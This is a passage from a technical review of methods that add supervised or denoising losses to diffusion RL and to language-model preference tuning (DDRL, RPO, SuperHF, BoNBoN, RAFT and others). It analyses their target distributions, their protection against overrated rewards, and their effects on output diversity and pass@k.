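DDRL (data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning) replaces the KL penalty with the denoising loss, computed on real data or on samples the reference model generated in advance. Unlike the KL penalty, this loss does not depend on the reference model's estimates in unfamiliar regions. Training also no longer needs a copy of the reference model in memory.

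The denoising loss corresponds to a forward KL, however, and the previous section showed that a forward KL penalty changes the target distribution. Ye and colleagues correct for this by transforming the reward. With supervised samples from a distribution $q$, DDRL maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[\lambda\Big(\frac{r(x_0)-Z}{\beta}\Big)\Big] - \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(\theta;q), \qquad \lambda(u) = -e^{-u}, \qquad Z=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

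Here $p_\theta$ is the diffusion model's distribution over outputs. Higher rewards still give higher values of $\lambda$, but the value can never exceed zero.

Their Theorem 3.1 has two parts. The first is that the denoising loss, with suitable weights for each step, equals the forward KL from $q$ to the model plus a constant. The second identifies the optimum. As in the earlier forward KL derivation, moving a little probability between outputs must bring no gain, so for some number $\Lambda$

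$$-e^{-(r(x_0)-Z)/\beta} + \frac{q(x_0)}{p(x_0)} = \Lambda$$

Setting $\Lambda=0$ gives $p(x_0) = q(x_0)\,e^{(r(x_0)-Z)/\beta}$. By the definition of $Z$, these probabilities sum to 1, so this is the optimum. It is the usual exponential target, with $q$ in place of the reference model. Ye and colleagues define $Z$ with samples from the reference model. If the supervised samples come from elsewhere, the result is exact only if the average in $Z$ is taken over those samples instead. The proof also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over denoising paths, which a real network can do only approximately.

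If the supervised samples come from the reference model, this target is the same as under an ordinary reverse KL penalty. The theorem therefore does not imply less reward hacking or more diversity than with a perfectly executed reverse KL penalty. Any advantage must come from computing the penalty on samples where the network's training is reliable. If the supervised samples are real data, the target is instead the data distribution reweighted by reward.

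### The gap between the theorem and the algorithm

The algorithm that Ye and colleagues ran omits $\lambda$, as NVIDIA's project page also states, and uses GRPO-style advantages instead. They say they did this to keep the reward scale comparable with that of other methods. But the proof depends on $\lambda$, and omitting it can change the target a great deal.

The previous section's example shows how much. A and B are good outputs, C is bad, and D is a one-in-a-million output that a faulty reward model overrates. With $\beta=0.1$ and supervised samples from the reference model:

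| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised samples | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.000001 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward divided by $\beta$ | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Reward after the transform $\lambda$ | −0.92 | −0.92 | −20,300 | −0.00004 |
| Target with $\lambda$ | 0.651 | 0.325 | 0.000005 | 0.024 |
| Target without $\lambda$ | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.905 |

The transform shrinks D's advantage over A from 10 to 0.92 and penalizes C very heavily. Without it, the objective is an ordinary reward with a forward KL penalty, and most of the probability goes to the overrated output. A is twice as likely as B in both targets, so omitting $\lambda$ affects the protection against hacking more than the balance between equally good outputs.

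The last row only approximates the implemented algorithm. In the GRPO-style advantage, subtracting the group average has little effect on the target, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward's weight vary with the model's current outputs. The algorithm also drops the step weights $w_t$ that make the denoising loss equal to the forward KL.

Training may never come close to either target. Ye and colleagues trained their video models for at most a few hundred iterations, with eight outputs per prompt. Fewer than one in 100,000 groups of eight would contain D, so the model would rarely receive D's reward unless earlier updates had already made D more common. Sharing weights may provide further protection, since a network that must keep denoising real clips accurately has less freedom to produce unrealistic ones. The theorem covers neither effect, so the case for the implemented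 algorithm rests mainly on experiments, including the blind comparisons in which people preferred its videos to the untuned model's.

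## Experiments on language models tuned with preferences

Most experiments that add a supervised loss to DPO train chat models of seven or eight billion parameters on a fixed set of preference pairs, with the preferred responses as supervised samples. Success is usually measured by win rate, which is how often a stronger language model prefers the trained model's answer to another answer to the same prompt. These experiments mainly test whether the added loss improves the outputs, and few measure how varied the outputs are.

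### Why preferred responses lose probability under DPO

The DPO loss falls as the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response widens. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the rejected response dominates this process. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the preferred response to 1 adds $\log(1/0.4) = 0.92$ to the gap. Lowering the rejected response from 0.10 to 0.04 adds just as much, and lowering it further can widen the gap without limit.

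This explains why training pushes the rejected response down, but not why the preferred one goes down with it. The second effect arises because both responses depend on the same network weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step of size $s$ changes the log-probability of the preferred response by about

$$s\,w\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

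where $w$ is the positive weight that DPO gives the pair. The change is negative when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This can happen when the responses resemble each other, so that their gradients point in similar directions, and the rejected response has the larger gradient. Two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in a single number are a likely case.

A supervised loss on the preferred response, with weight $\alpha$, adds $s\,\alpha\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ to the change. The preferred response then gains probability if

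$$\alpha > w\left(\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2} - 1\right)$$

If the ratio in the brackets is 1.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, then $w$ starts at 0.05 and $\alpha$ must exceed 0.025. When the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 30, $w$ has fallen to about 0.005 and an $\alpha$ of 0.0025 would be enough. A fixed weight that is just large enough at the start is therefore about ten times larger than necessary by then.

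When the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Cho and colleagues report such a shift towards responses outside the training data, the danger that the three-response example in the previous section illustrated. But a fall in the probability of the preferred responses does not by itself show that the model has become worse, because a model can write good answers that are not in the dataset. In the experiments below, DPO models easily beat their reference models even as this probability falls.

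### RPO against DPO

Liu and colleagues tested RPO, the combination of DPO and a supervised loss that they had derived from a worst-case reward, on two models that had already undergone supervised training on dialogues. They tuned a version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and a version of Gemma 7B on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. The coefficient of the supervised loss was 0.005 for both models, and all other settings were the same for DPO and RPO.

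In MT-Bench, one of the tests, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares answers to 805 questions with its own, and the benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

| | Mistral, before | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, before | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the model before tuning (%) | – | 77.3 | 79.0 | – | 67.3 | 71.7 |
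| MT-Bench score | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 4.7 | 17.3 | 21.0 | 4.6 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | 7.2 | 21.2 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

RPO scores higher in every row, but usually by a small margin. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56 per cent of the time for Mistral and 54 per cent for Gemma. With so few prompts, the true rate for Mistral could plausibly be between 48 and 64 per cent. On AlpacaEval, the gain for Mistral shrinks from 3.7 to 2.1 points after the correction for length, so longer answers probably account for part of the gain.

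The results also omit the variation between training runs. For Mistral, Liu and colleagues followed the training setup of an officially released DPO model. That model has a length-controlled win rate of 13.2 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for their own DPO run. This 8-point difference between two models with nominally similar DPO training is nearly four times the gain from the supervised loss.

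A further experiment on Gemma used a supervised loss averaged over the tokens of each response, with a coefficient of 0.2. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 49.9 per cent with RPO, 45.3 per cent with DPO and 45.4 per cent before tuning. On easy science questions, RPO scored 79.1 per cent and DPO 75.7 per cent. The two were nearly equal on harder science questions and basic programming problems.

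Liu and colleagues take the falling probability of preferred responses under DPO as a sign of overoptimisation, and they found that this probability stayed notably higher under RPO. The supervised loss raises it directly, so the finding confirms that the loss works as intended but is weak evidence of less reward hacking. The GPT-4 judgements are better evidence because they were not part of the training, and they show a small advantage for RPO.

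### The likelihood term in reasoning

The same kind of term had a much larger effect in 2024 experiments on mathematical reasoning by Pang and colleagues. They had Llama 2 70B Chat produce 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, trained on the pairs and repeated the cycle with the new model. They applied a supervised weight of 1 to the average log-likelihood per token and set $\beta$ to 0.1.

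The model solved 55.6 per cent of the test problems before this training. One round of plain DPO raised this to 61.8 per cent, while one round of DPO with the likelihood term raised it to 73.1 per cent. After four rounds with the term, accuracy was 81.6 per cent. Newer models solve nearly all of these problems, so only the gap between the two losses still matters.

One plausible reason for the larger effect is that correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem share most of their text. By the gradient argument above, lowering the probability of the incorrect solution then easily lowers that of the correct one. A mathematics problem also has fewer acceptable responses than an open conversation, so probability that moves away from the known correct solutions can easily end up on wrong answers.

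### The size of the supervised weight

Published supervised weights are hard to compare because some studies apply them to the log-likelihood of the whole response and others to the average per token. For a response of 200 tokens, the same weight has 200 times as much effect when applied to the whole response. The table converts the weights to a common scale, assuming that RPO's 0.005 applies to the whole-response log-likelihood.

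| Experiment | Published weight | Applied to | Equivalent weight on a whole 200-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, chat | 0.005 | Whole response | 0.005 |
| RPO, mathematics and code | 0.2 | Average per token | 0.001 |
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | Average per token | 0.005 |
| Best value in the 2026 sweep described below | 0.03 | Apparently average per token | 0.00015 |

The units also matter for the main objection to a fixed weight. The previous section showed that the preference part of the gradient shrinks during training while the supervised part stays constant, so the supervised part eventually dominates. Cho and colleagues add that with the common settings $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the supervised part is at least ten times as large as the preference part from the start. They argue that this moves the model away from the reference model and increases the risk of overfitting.

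Their calculation is correct for the log-likelihood of a whole response. Pang and colleagues used the same two numbers but divided the log-likelihood by the response's length. For a 200-token response, the supervised part then starts at 0.005 and the preference part at 0.05, and the supervised part becomes the larger one only when the gap between the log-ratios exceeds about 29. The objection still applies later in training, when the model has learned the preference and continues to imitate the preferred response.

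Cho and colleagues also plotted the combined loss for a single pair at four weights. At 0.01 and 0.1 the loss had the same weakness as DPO, at 1 it favoured raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one, and at 10 it favoured large departures from the reference model. They propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the model's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. Pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero then lowers the loss by only a limited amount. If the mixture is equal and the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least half of its reference probability. For a single pair, however, the optimum still gives the preferred response a probability of 1, as it does with the supervised loss, and so reduces diversity just as much.

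Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, starting from a version with supervised training, and tested weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the supervised loss. They stopped at 0.5 because the weighted loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4. That is normal for one token but far too low for a whole response, so the table above treats the weight as applying to the average per token.

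The best weight on AlpacaEval was 0.03:

| | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with a supervised loss, weight 0.03 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. The supervised loss barely changed this share and left the win rate without the length correction unchanged. The 1.8-point gain in the first column is probably an overestimate, because Yuan and colleagues chose the best of five weights on the same benchmark they used for the final comparison.

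HyPO, their own method, has no supervised loss. It changes how DPO treats pairs for which the reference model favours the rejected response. DPO gives such a pair less weight as the model improves on the reference model, even if the model still ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference model's log-probability gap is −3 and the current model's is −1. DPO then gives the pair a weight of only 0.12. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs, which raises the weight to 0.73. The reference model favoured the rejected response in about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs, even when it had already been trained on preferences.

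In this experiment, a supervised loss helped much less than correcting the comparison, even though it should help with exactly these pairs because it does not depend on the reference model (see the previous section). A supervised loss on the preferred response also tends to make similar rejected responses more probable, as Pang and colleagues saw when they trained on correct solutions alone. It can therefore raise the probability of both responses without changing which one is more probable.

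### Imitation of the model's own best samples

The methods described so far take their supervised samples from a fixed dataset. Two early methods instead generated them with the model itself and used a reward to pick the best.

SuperHF, which Mukobi and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces reinforcement learning with repeated imitation. The model writes, for example, 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model selects the best, and the model takes one training step on it before the cycle repeats. The loss is

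$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the selected answers. Both terms are forward KLs. In this form, the loss therefore amounts to a supervised loss on the model's own best samples plus a supervised loss on samples from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

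To test the second term, Mukobi and colleagues trained the original LLaMA 7B with the term's coefficient set to 0 and to 0.35. They used the METEOR score to measure how similar the model's answers to different prompts were. Without the second term, the model reached the highest reward but ended up giving very similar answers. With it, the reward levelled off slightly lower and the similarity hardly changed from its starting value. Staying close to the reference model therefore protected the model from collapse, while imitating its own best samples did not, which agrees with the theory of repeated best-of-$n$ selection. Because the score compared only answers to different prompts, the experiment does not show whether the model could still give several different answers to the same prompt.

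SuperHF was also easier to train than PPO. In a search over training settings with 100 runs, 37 per cent of the PPO runs diverged and 15 per cent raised the reward, compared with 85 per cent for SuperHF. When GPT-4 compared eight models in pairs, the SuperHF model trained from an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA came first. The SuperHF model trained from the untuned LLaMA did poorly, as did both PPO models. Each SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run.

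The second early method is BoNBoN, from *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024). It aims to train a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-$n$ sampling would select. Imitating the best sample uses only one of the $n$ outputs, so BoNBoN adds a contrastive loss that compares the best sample with the worst.

The contrastive loss has a definite target, which follows from the earlier formula for best-of-$n$ selection. Averaged over sets of $n$ samples, the log-ratio of the best sample should exceed that of the worst by

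$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

For $n = 8$ this target is about 18. The loss is the squared difference between the actual gap and the target, so it rises once the gap exceeds the target, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The supervised loss keeps the best sample likely in absolute terms.

In experiments with Pythia 2.8B, a small and now outdated model, BoNBoN achieved higher win rates than DPO at a given distance from the reference model. But a model can stay close to the reference model and still lose diversity. The reverse KL between the best-of-8 distribution and the reference model is only $\log 8 - 7/8$, or about 1.2, yet best-of-8 selection almost eliminates the slightly lower-scoring of two equally likely outputs, as in the earlier best-of-4 example. The more closely BoNBoN imitates the best-of-8 distribution, the more completely it removes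 such outputs.

### Training in sequence and training on both losses

When the supervised samples come from an outside dataset, developers often train on one loss and then the other, and the second stage can partly undo the first. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) study this problem with DPO followed by supervised training, the reverse of the order used for InstructGPT. They prove for a simplified model that, with some datasets, the result stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts.

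An alternative is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses at every step, but this takes more memory and time. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that need less of both. ALRIGHT chooses one loss at random for each update, taking DPO with probability $\lambda$. On average this optimises $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$, and they prove that the gap to the best compromise shrinks towards zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is from the lowest value that training on it alone can reach. It multiplies the DPO distance by $\lambda$ and the supervised distance by $1-\lambda$, then updates on the loss with the larger result.

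The experiments used Llama 3 8B, with human preference data for DPO and instruction data written by GPT-4 for the supervised loss. The sequential runs divided their training time between the two losses in corresponding proportions. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo judged the model's response better than one from the preference data.

| | MMLU (%), $\lambda$ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 | Win rate (%), $\lambda$ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 |
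|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Weighted sum | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

All three ways of training on both losses have win rates at least 18 points above sequential training. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues found nearly as large a difference between DPO with and without a supervised loss. The differences on MMLU are small and less consistent. Fernando and colleagues write that their two methods always surpass the others on MMLU, but each falls below sequential training at one value of $\lambda$.

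The weighted sum took up to 58 per cent longer than sequential training on this model, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT needed little extra time. The weighted sum takes longer because its two losses use different datasets. RPO avoids the extra time by reusing DPO's preferred responses.

### What these studies measured about diversity

Among the main tests of the combined loss, only SuperHF's include a diversity measure, which is based on similarity across prompts. Liu and colleagues report win rates, benchmark scores and the probability of preferred responses. Yuan and colleagues compare DPO with and without the supervised loss by win rates and correctly ranked pairs. Fernando and colleagues use win rates, MMLU, the values of the two losses and the use of computing resources. The BoNBoN paper plots win rates against KL divergence and response length.

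Pang and colleagues provide indirect evidence about output diversity. Taking the most common answer among 32 samples raised their final model's accuracy from 81.6 to 88.7 per cent. This can only help if the sampled answers differ, so the model had not collapsed onto one answer per problem. The gain was larger before training, from 55.6 to 70.7 per cent, but the difference may partly reflect that the final model had fewer wrong answers to outvote. These figures do not show how many different correct solutions the final model could produce.

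Other studies measured diversity after preference tuning, but without adding a supervised loss. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning on the early model LLaMA 7B. When the model summarized online posts, reinforcement learning made its outputs less diverse, within and across prompts. When it followed general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in diversity, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, although later work often cites the study as if reinforcement learning always reduced diversity.

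A 2026 comparison of post-training methods by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised tuning and others during DPO. A study that measures only the change during DPO can therefore miss most of the loss when that loss occurred in the earlier supervised stage.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on how the form of the preference loss affects diversity. Kim and colleagues treat DPO as a way to estimate the ratio of how often people prefer one response to how often they prefer the other. Many losses can estimate this ratio, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model they all lead to the same target, but they differ in how much weight they give each pair during training. Kim and colleagues recommend a loss called SBA, which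 gives more weight to pairs that the model already separates clearly, whereas DPO gives such pairs less.

They compared their losses with f-DPO, which replaces the reverse KL penalty behind DPO with another divergence, and with f-PO, which changes how the method measures the distance to DPO's target. All runs used Pythia 2.8B, the same dialogue data and the same $\beta$, with GPT-4 as judge. The table shows some of their results.

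| | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Win rate against the model before preference tuning (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 33.5 | – | 3.51 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 | 0.145 | 0.336 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.35 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| f-DPO, α-divergence | 47.5 | 64.0 | 3.13 | 0.123 | 0.332 |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | 52.0 | 70.0 | 2.72 | 0.139 | 0.299 |
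| f-DPO, χ² | 53.5 | 72.0 | 2.37 | 0.134 | 0.279 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 | 0.154 | 0.283 |
| SBA | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 | 0.132 | 0.340 |

DPO reduced diversity on all three measures. Across the four f-DPO rows, higher win rates came with lower entropy. The χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs, gave the lowest entropy of the four. Protecting against unfamiliar outputs therefore does not necessarily protect diversity, as the theory suggested.

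The forward KL row is the closest to a supervised loss on reference samples, because the penalty is the same apart from a constant. Kim and colleagues attribute the model's high entropy to the forward KL's mode-covering nature. But the model's win rate against the preferred responses is only 1 point higher than before preference tuning, so it has kept its diversity largely by changing little.

The formula for the loss suggests why. A pair has almost no further influence on training once its reward gap reaches 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO reaches this gap when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 50. With the forward KL, the implied reward of a response is $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, up to a constant. If the probability of the preferred response doesn't change, the gap reaches 5 when the rejected response becomes only 51 times less likely, a log-ratio of −3.9. The same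 $\beta$ therefore allows very different amounts of tuning under the two divergences. A fair comparison would vary $\beta$ for each divergence and plot the frontier of win rate and diversity.

SBA has both a higher win rate and a higher entropy than DPO, so the trade-off is not inevitable. It also did better on both measures in summarisation with the larger GPT-J model, where its win rate against the preferred summaries was 61 per cent compared with 47 per cent for DPO, and its entropy was 0.318 compared with 0.276. The win rates in the dialogue experiment are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of about 200 prompts, and with so few prompts a difference of 8.5 points could be due to chance. The result still counts against the idea that a developer needs a supervised loss to keep diversity, since changing the weight of each pair may also keep it.

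### Whether supervised tuning narrows the output

Two studies from 2026 measured how a supervised loss alone affects output diversity, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, conclude that supervised tuning narrows the range of outputs. Skobelev and colleagues (2026) find that it can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

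Klypa and Cherednichenko tuned models from several families, including the pretrained-only models OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. They took training data for general instructions from Alpaca and UltraFeedback. Their tests included story continuations and NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that call for several distinct answers. In their account, outputs become less diverse because the model overfits to the dominant patterns in a small dataset, neglecting the rare ones, and because it forgets some of the varied material it learned in pretraining. They propose a modified supervised loss, TOFU, to counter both problems.

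Skobelev and colleagues tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large social surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. On the surveys, three of the four models started with collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the respondents. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level. On the programming problems, the ratio of model to human collision probability started between 0.74 and 1.64, and tuning moved it closer to 1 from both above and below.

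They also derive why the direction can vary. Let $p$ be the target distribution for a prompt and $\hat q$ the tuned model's distribution, which depends on the particular sample of training data. Let $b = \mathbb{E}[\hat q] - p$ be the average error. The collision probability $C$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat q)] - C(p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat q)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\lVert b\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\,p\cdot b}_{\text{alignment}}$$

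The first two terms are never negative, so they can only make the model less diverse than the target. The alignment term can be positive or negative. The survey question that 90 per cent of people answer with yes, for which $C(p) = 0.82$, shows each of them at work:

| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes half the time | 0 | 0.32 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
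| Always answers yes | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Always repeats the one human answer it saw | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. A model that memorises one respondent's answer is right on average over the respondents it could have been trained on, but each trained copy gives only one answer. Alpaca pairs each instruction with a single demonstration, so the model must infer from other prompts how varied the answers should be. A survey includes many people's answers to the same question, so the training data contains the right spread.

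The two studies also measure diversity against different baselines. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare a tuned model with the same model before tuning. A pretrained model has learned from a vast range of text, which is much more varied than the Alpaca demonstrations written by an earlier OpenAI model. Skobelev and colleagues compare the tuned model with the people whose answers it should imitate, and before tuning, most of their models gave less diverse answers than those people. In both studies, diversity moved towards that of the supervised samples, which were less diverse than the starting model's output in the first study and often more diverse in the second.

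Neither study combined the supervised loss with a preference loss, but the comparison suggests how the combination would affect output diversity. Preference datasets usually contain one preferred response per prompt, so they resemble Alpaca more than a survey. A supervised loss on those responses is therefore likely to reduce diversity in a model whose outputs start out diverse. Applying the supervised loss to several different preferred responses per prompt should reduce this effect.

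## Experiments on language models with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming allow a cleaner test than open conversation, because a program can compare an answer with the known result or run the code. The reward then has few errors to exploit, and every correct answer gets the same score. As the theory showed, the target distribution under a KL penalty therefore keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, so any narrowing among them comes from the training process, not the objective. Pass@k reveals the loss of diversity, because if tuning has removed some kinds of solution, the tuned model will beat the untuned one on a single attempt but fall behind when each has hundreds.

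Checkable answers also make it easy to separate learning from successes and learning from failures. Training only on the model's own correct answers amounts to a supervised loss on self-generated samples, while reinforcement learning usually also lowers the probability of wrong answers.

### Learning from successes only

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In RAFT, the model writes four answers to each problem, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the supervised loss. Training updates the model more than once on each batch, so the later updates use answers from a slightly older version of the model. RAFT++ corrects for this with the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three mathematics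 benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, +1 for correct and −1 for wrong answers | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models, so ignoring the failures reduced accuracy very little. The training curves differed more. RAFT++ improved faster at first, slowed noticeably around iteration 100, and then fell behind GRPO. Its token entropy fell much faster than GRPO's on both models, and its progress slowed once the entropy had settled at a low level.

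To test whether the low entropy caused the slowdown, Xiong and colleagues relaxed the clipping for the Llama model. The usual limit of 20 per cent removes any incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one batch, but it hardly restricts a token that already has a probability of 0.9. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent therefore mainly helps unlikely tokens. The change kept the entropy steadier, and the model overtook ordinary RAFT++ later in training. This supports their explanation, although the higher limit also permits larger updates.

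The accuracies in this study are averages over 16 samples per problem, which estimate pass@1. They do not show whether RAFT++ made the model unable to solve any problems it could solve before.

### Successes against failures

Zhu and colleagues measured this directly by splitting the reinforcement learning loss in two. Positive-only training uses just the model's correct answers and raises their probability, while negative-only training uses just the wrong answers and lowers theirs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem, and then drew 256 answers to each test problem.

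| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with a weight of 0.1 on correct answers | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

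On MATH, positive-only training raised pass@1 by 11 points but lowered pass@256 by almost 6. The test set has 5,000 problems, so the number the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell by nearly 300. It already did worse than the untuned model with only four attempts per problem. Its entropy dropped quickly, while negative-only training kept entropy close to its starting level. PPO and GRPO were in between.

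The results on AIME 2025 are much less precise because the competition has only 30 problems. The drop from 46.7 to 43.3 is one problem, and the rise to 53.3 is two. Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that negative-only training consistently improves pass@k for every k up to 256, but on MATH it only equals the untuned model at 128 and 256 attempts. It preserved the range of problems the model could solve while raising pass@1 by over 12 points, but there is little sign that it extended that range.

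Zhu and colleagues sampled every version of this model at a temperature of 0.6. This may explain part of the gap between the two methods, because a low-entropy model might recover some of its pass@256 at a higher temperature.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long reasoning stage called "thinking". Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off, knowing that this left some of its abilities unused. Negative-only training raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent and GRPO raised it to 93.9, close to the original model's 94.5 per cent with thinking switched on. Positive-only training brought no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23, another competition set. It seems to have entrenched the model's weaker way of answering by reinforcing the answers it already gave.

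With negative-only training, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. The version with a weight of 0.1 on correct answers did not show this decline, so a small amount of positive reinforcement appears to stabilise training.

### What one sample does to the token probabilities

A language model computes its token probabilities by applying the softmax function to scores called logits. Suppose the model has sampled token $y$, and let $\pi_v$ be the probability of token $v$ before the update. If the answer was correct, a step of size $s$ changes the logits by

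$$\Delta z_y = s\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = -s\,\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

If the answer was wrong, both signs reverse. Zhu and colleagues give formulas with an extra factor $\pi_y$, but the loss in their experiments divides by the token's probability when it was sampled, which cancels that factor at the first step.

Suppose the next token determines whether the answer is correct. Tokens A and B lead to correct answers, and C leads to a wrong one. The table shows the probabilities after one update with $s = 1$.

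| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| The model sampled A, and training reinforces it | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| The model sampled B, and training reinforces it | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| The model sampled C, and training penalises it | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 2.0 |

Reinforcing A takes probability from B, even though B is just as good, whereas penalising C raises the probability of both A and B. This is the core of Zhu and colleagues' explanation, which accounts well for a single update.

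It cannot be the whole explanation, because the two methods have the same gradient on average. If $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly, the positive-only loss is $-p$ and the negative-only loss is $1-p$. These losses differ by a constant, so with exact gradients the two methods would produce identical models. In the example, the average logit changes, weighted by each sample's probability, are +0.10 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.16 for C under both methods.

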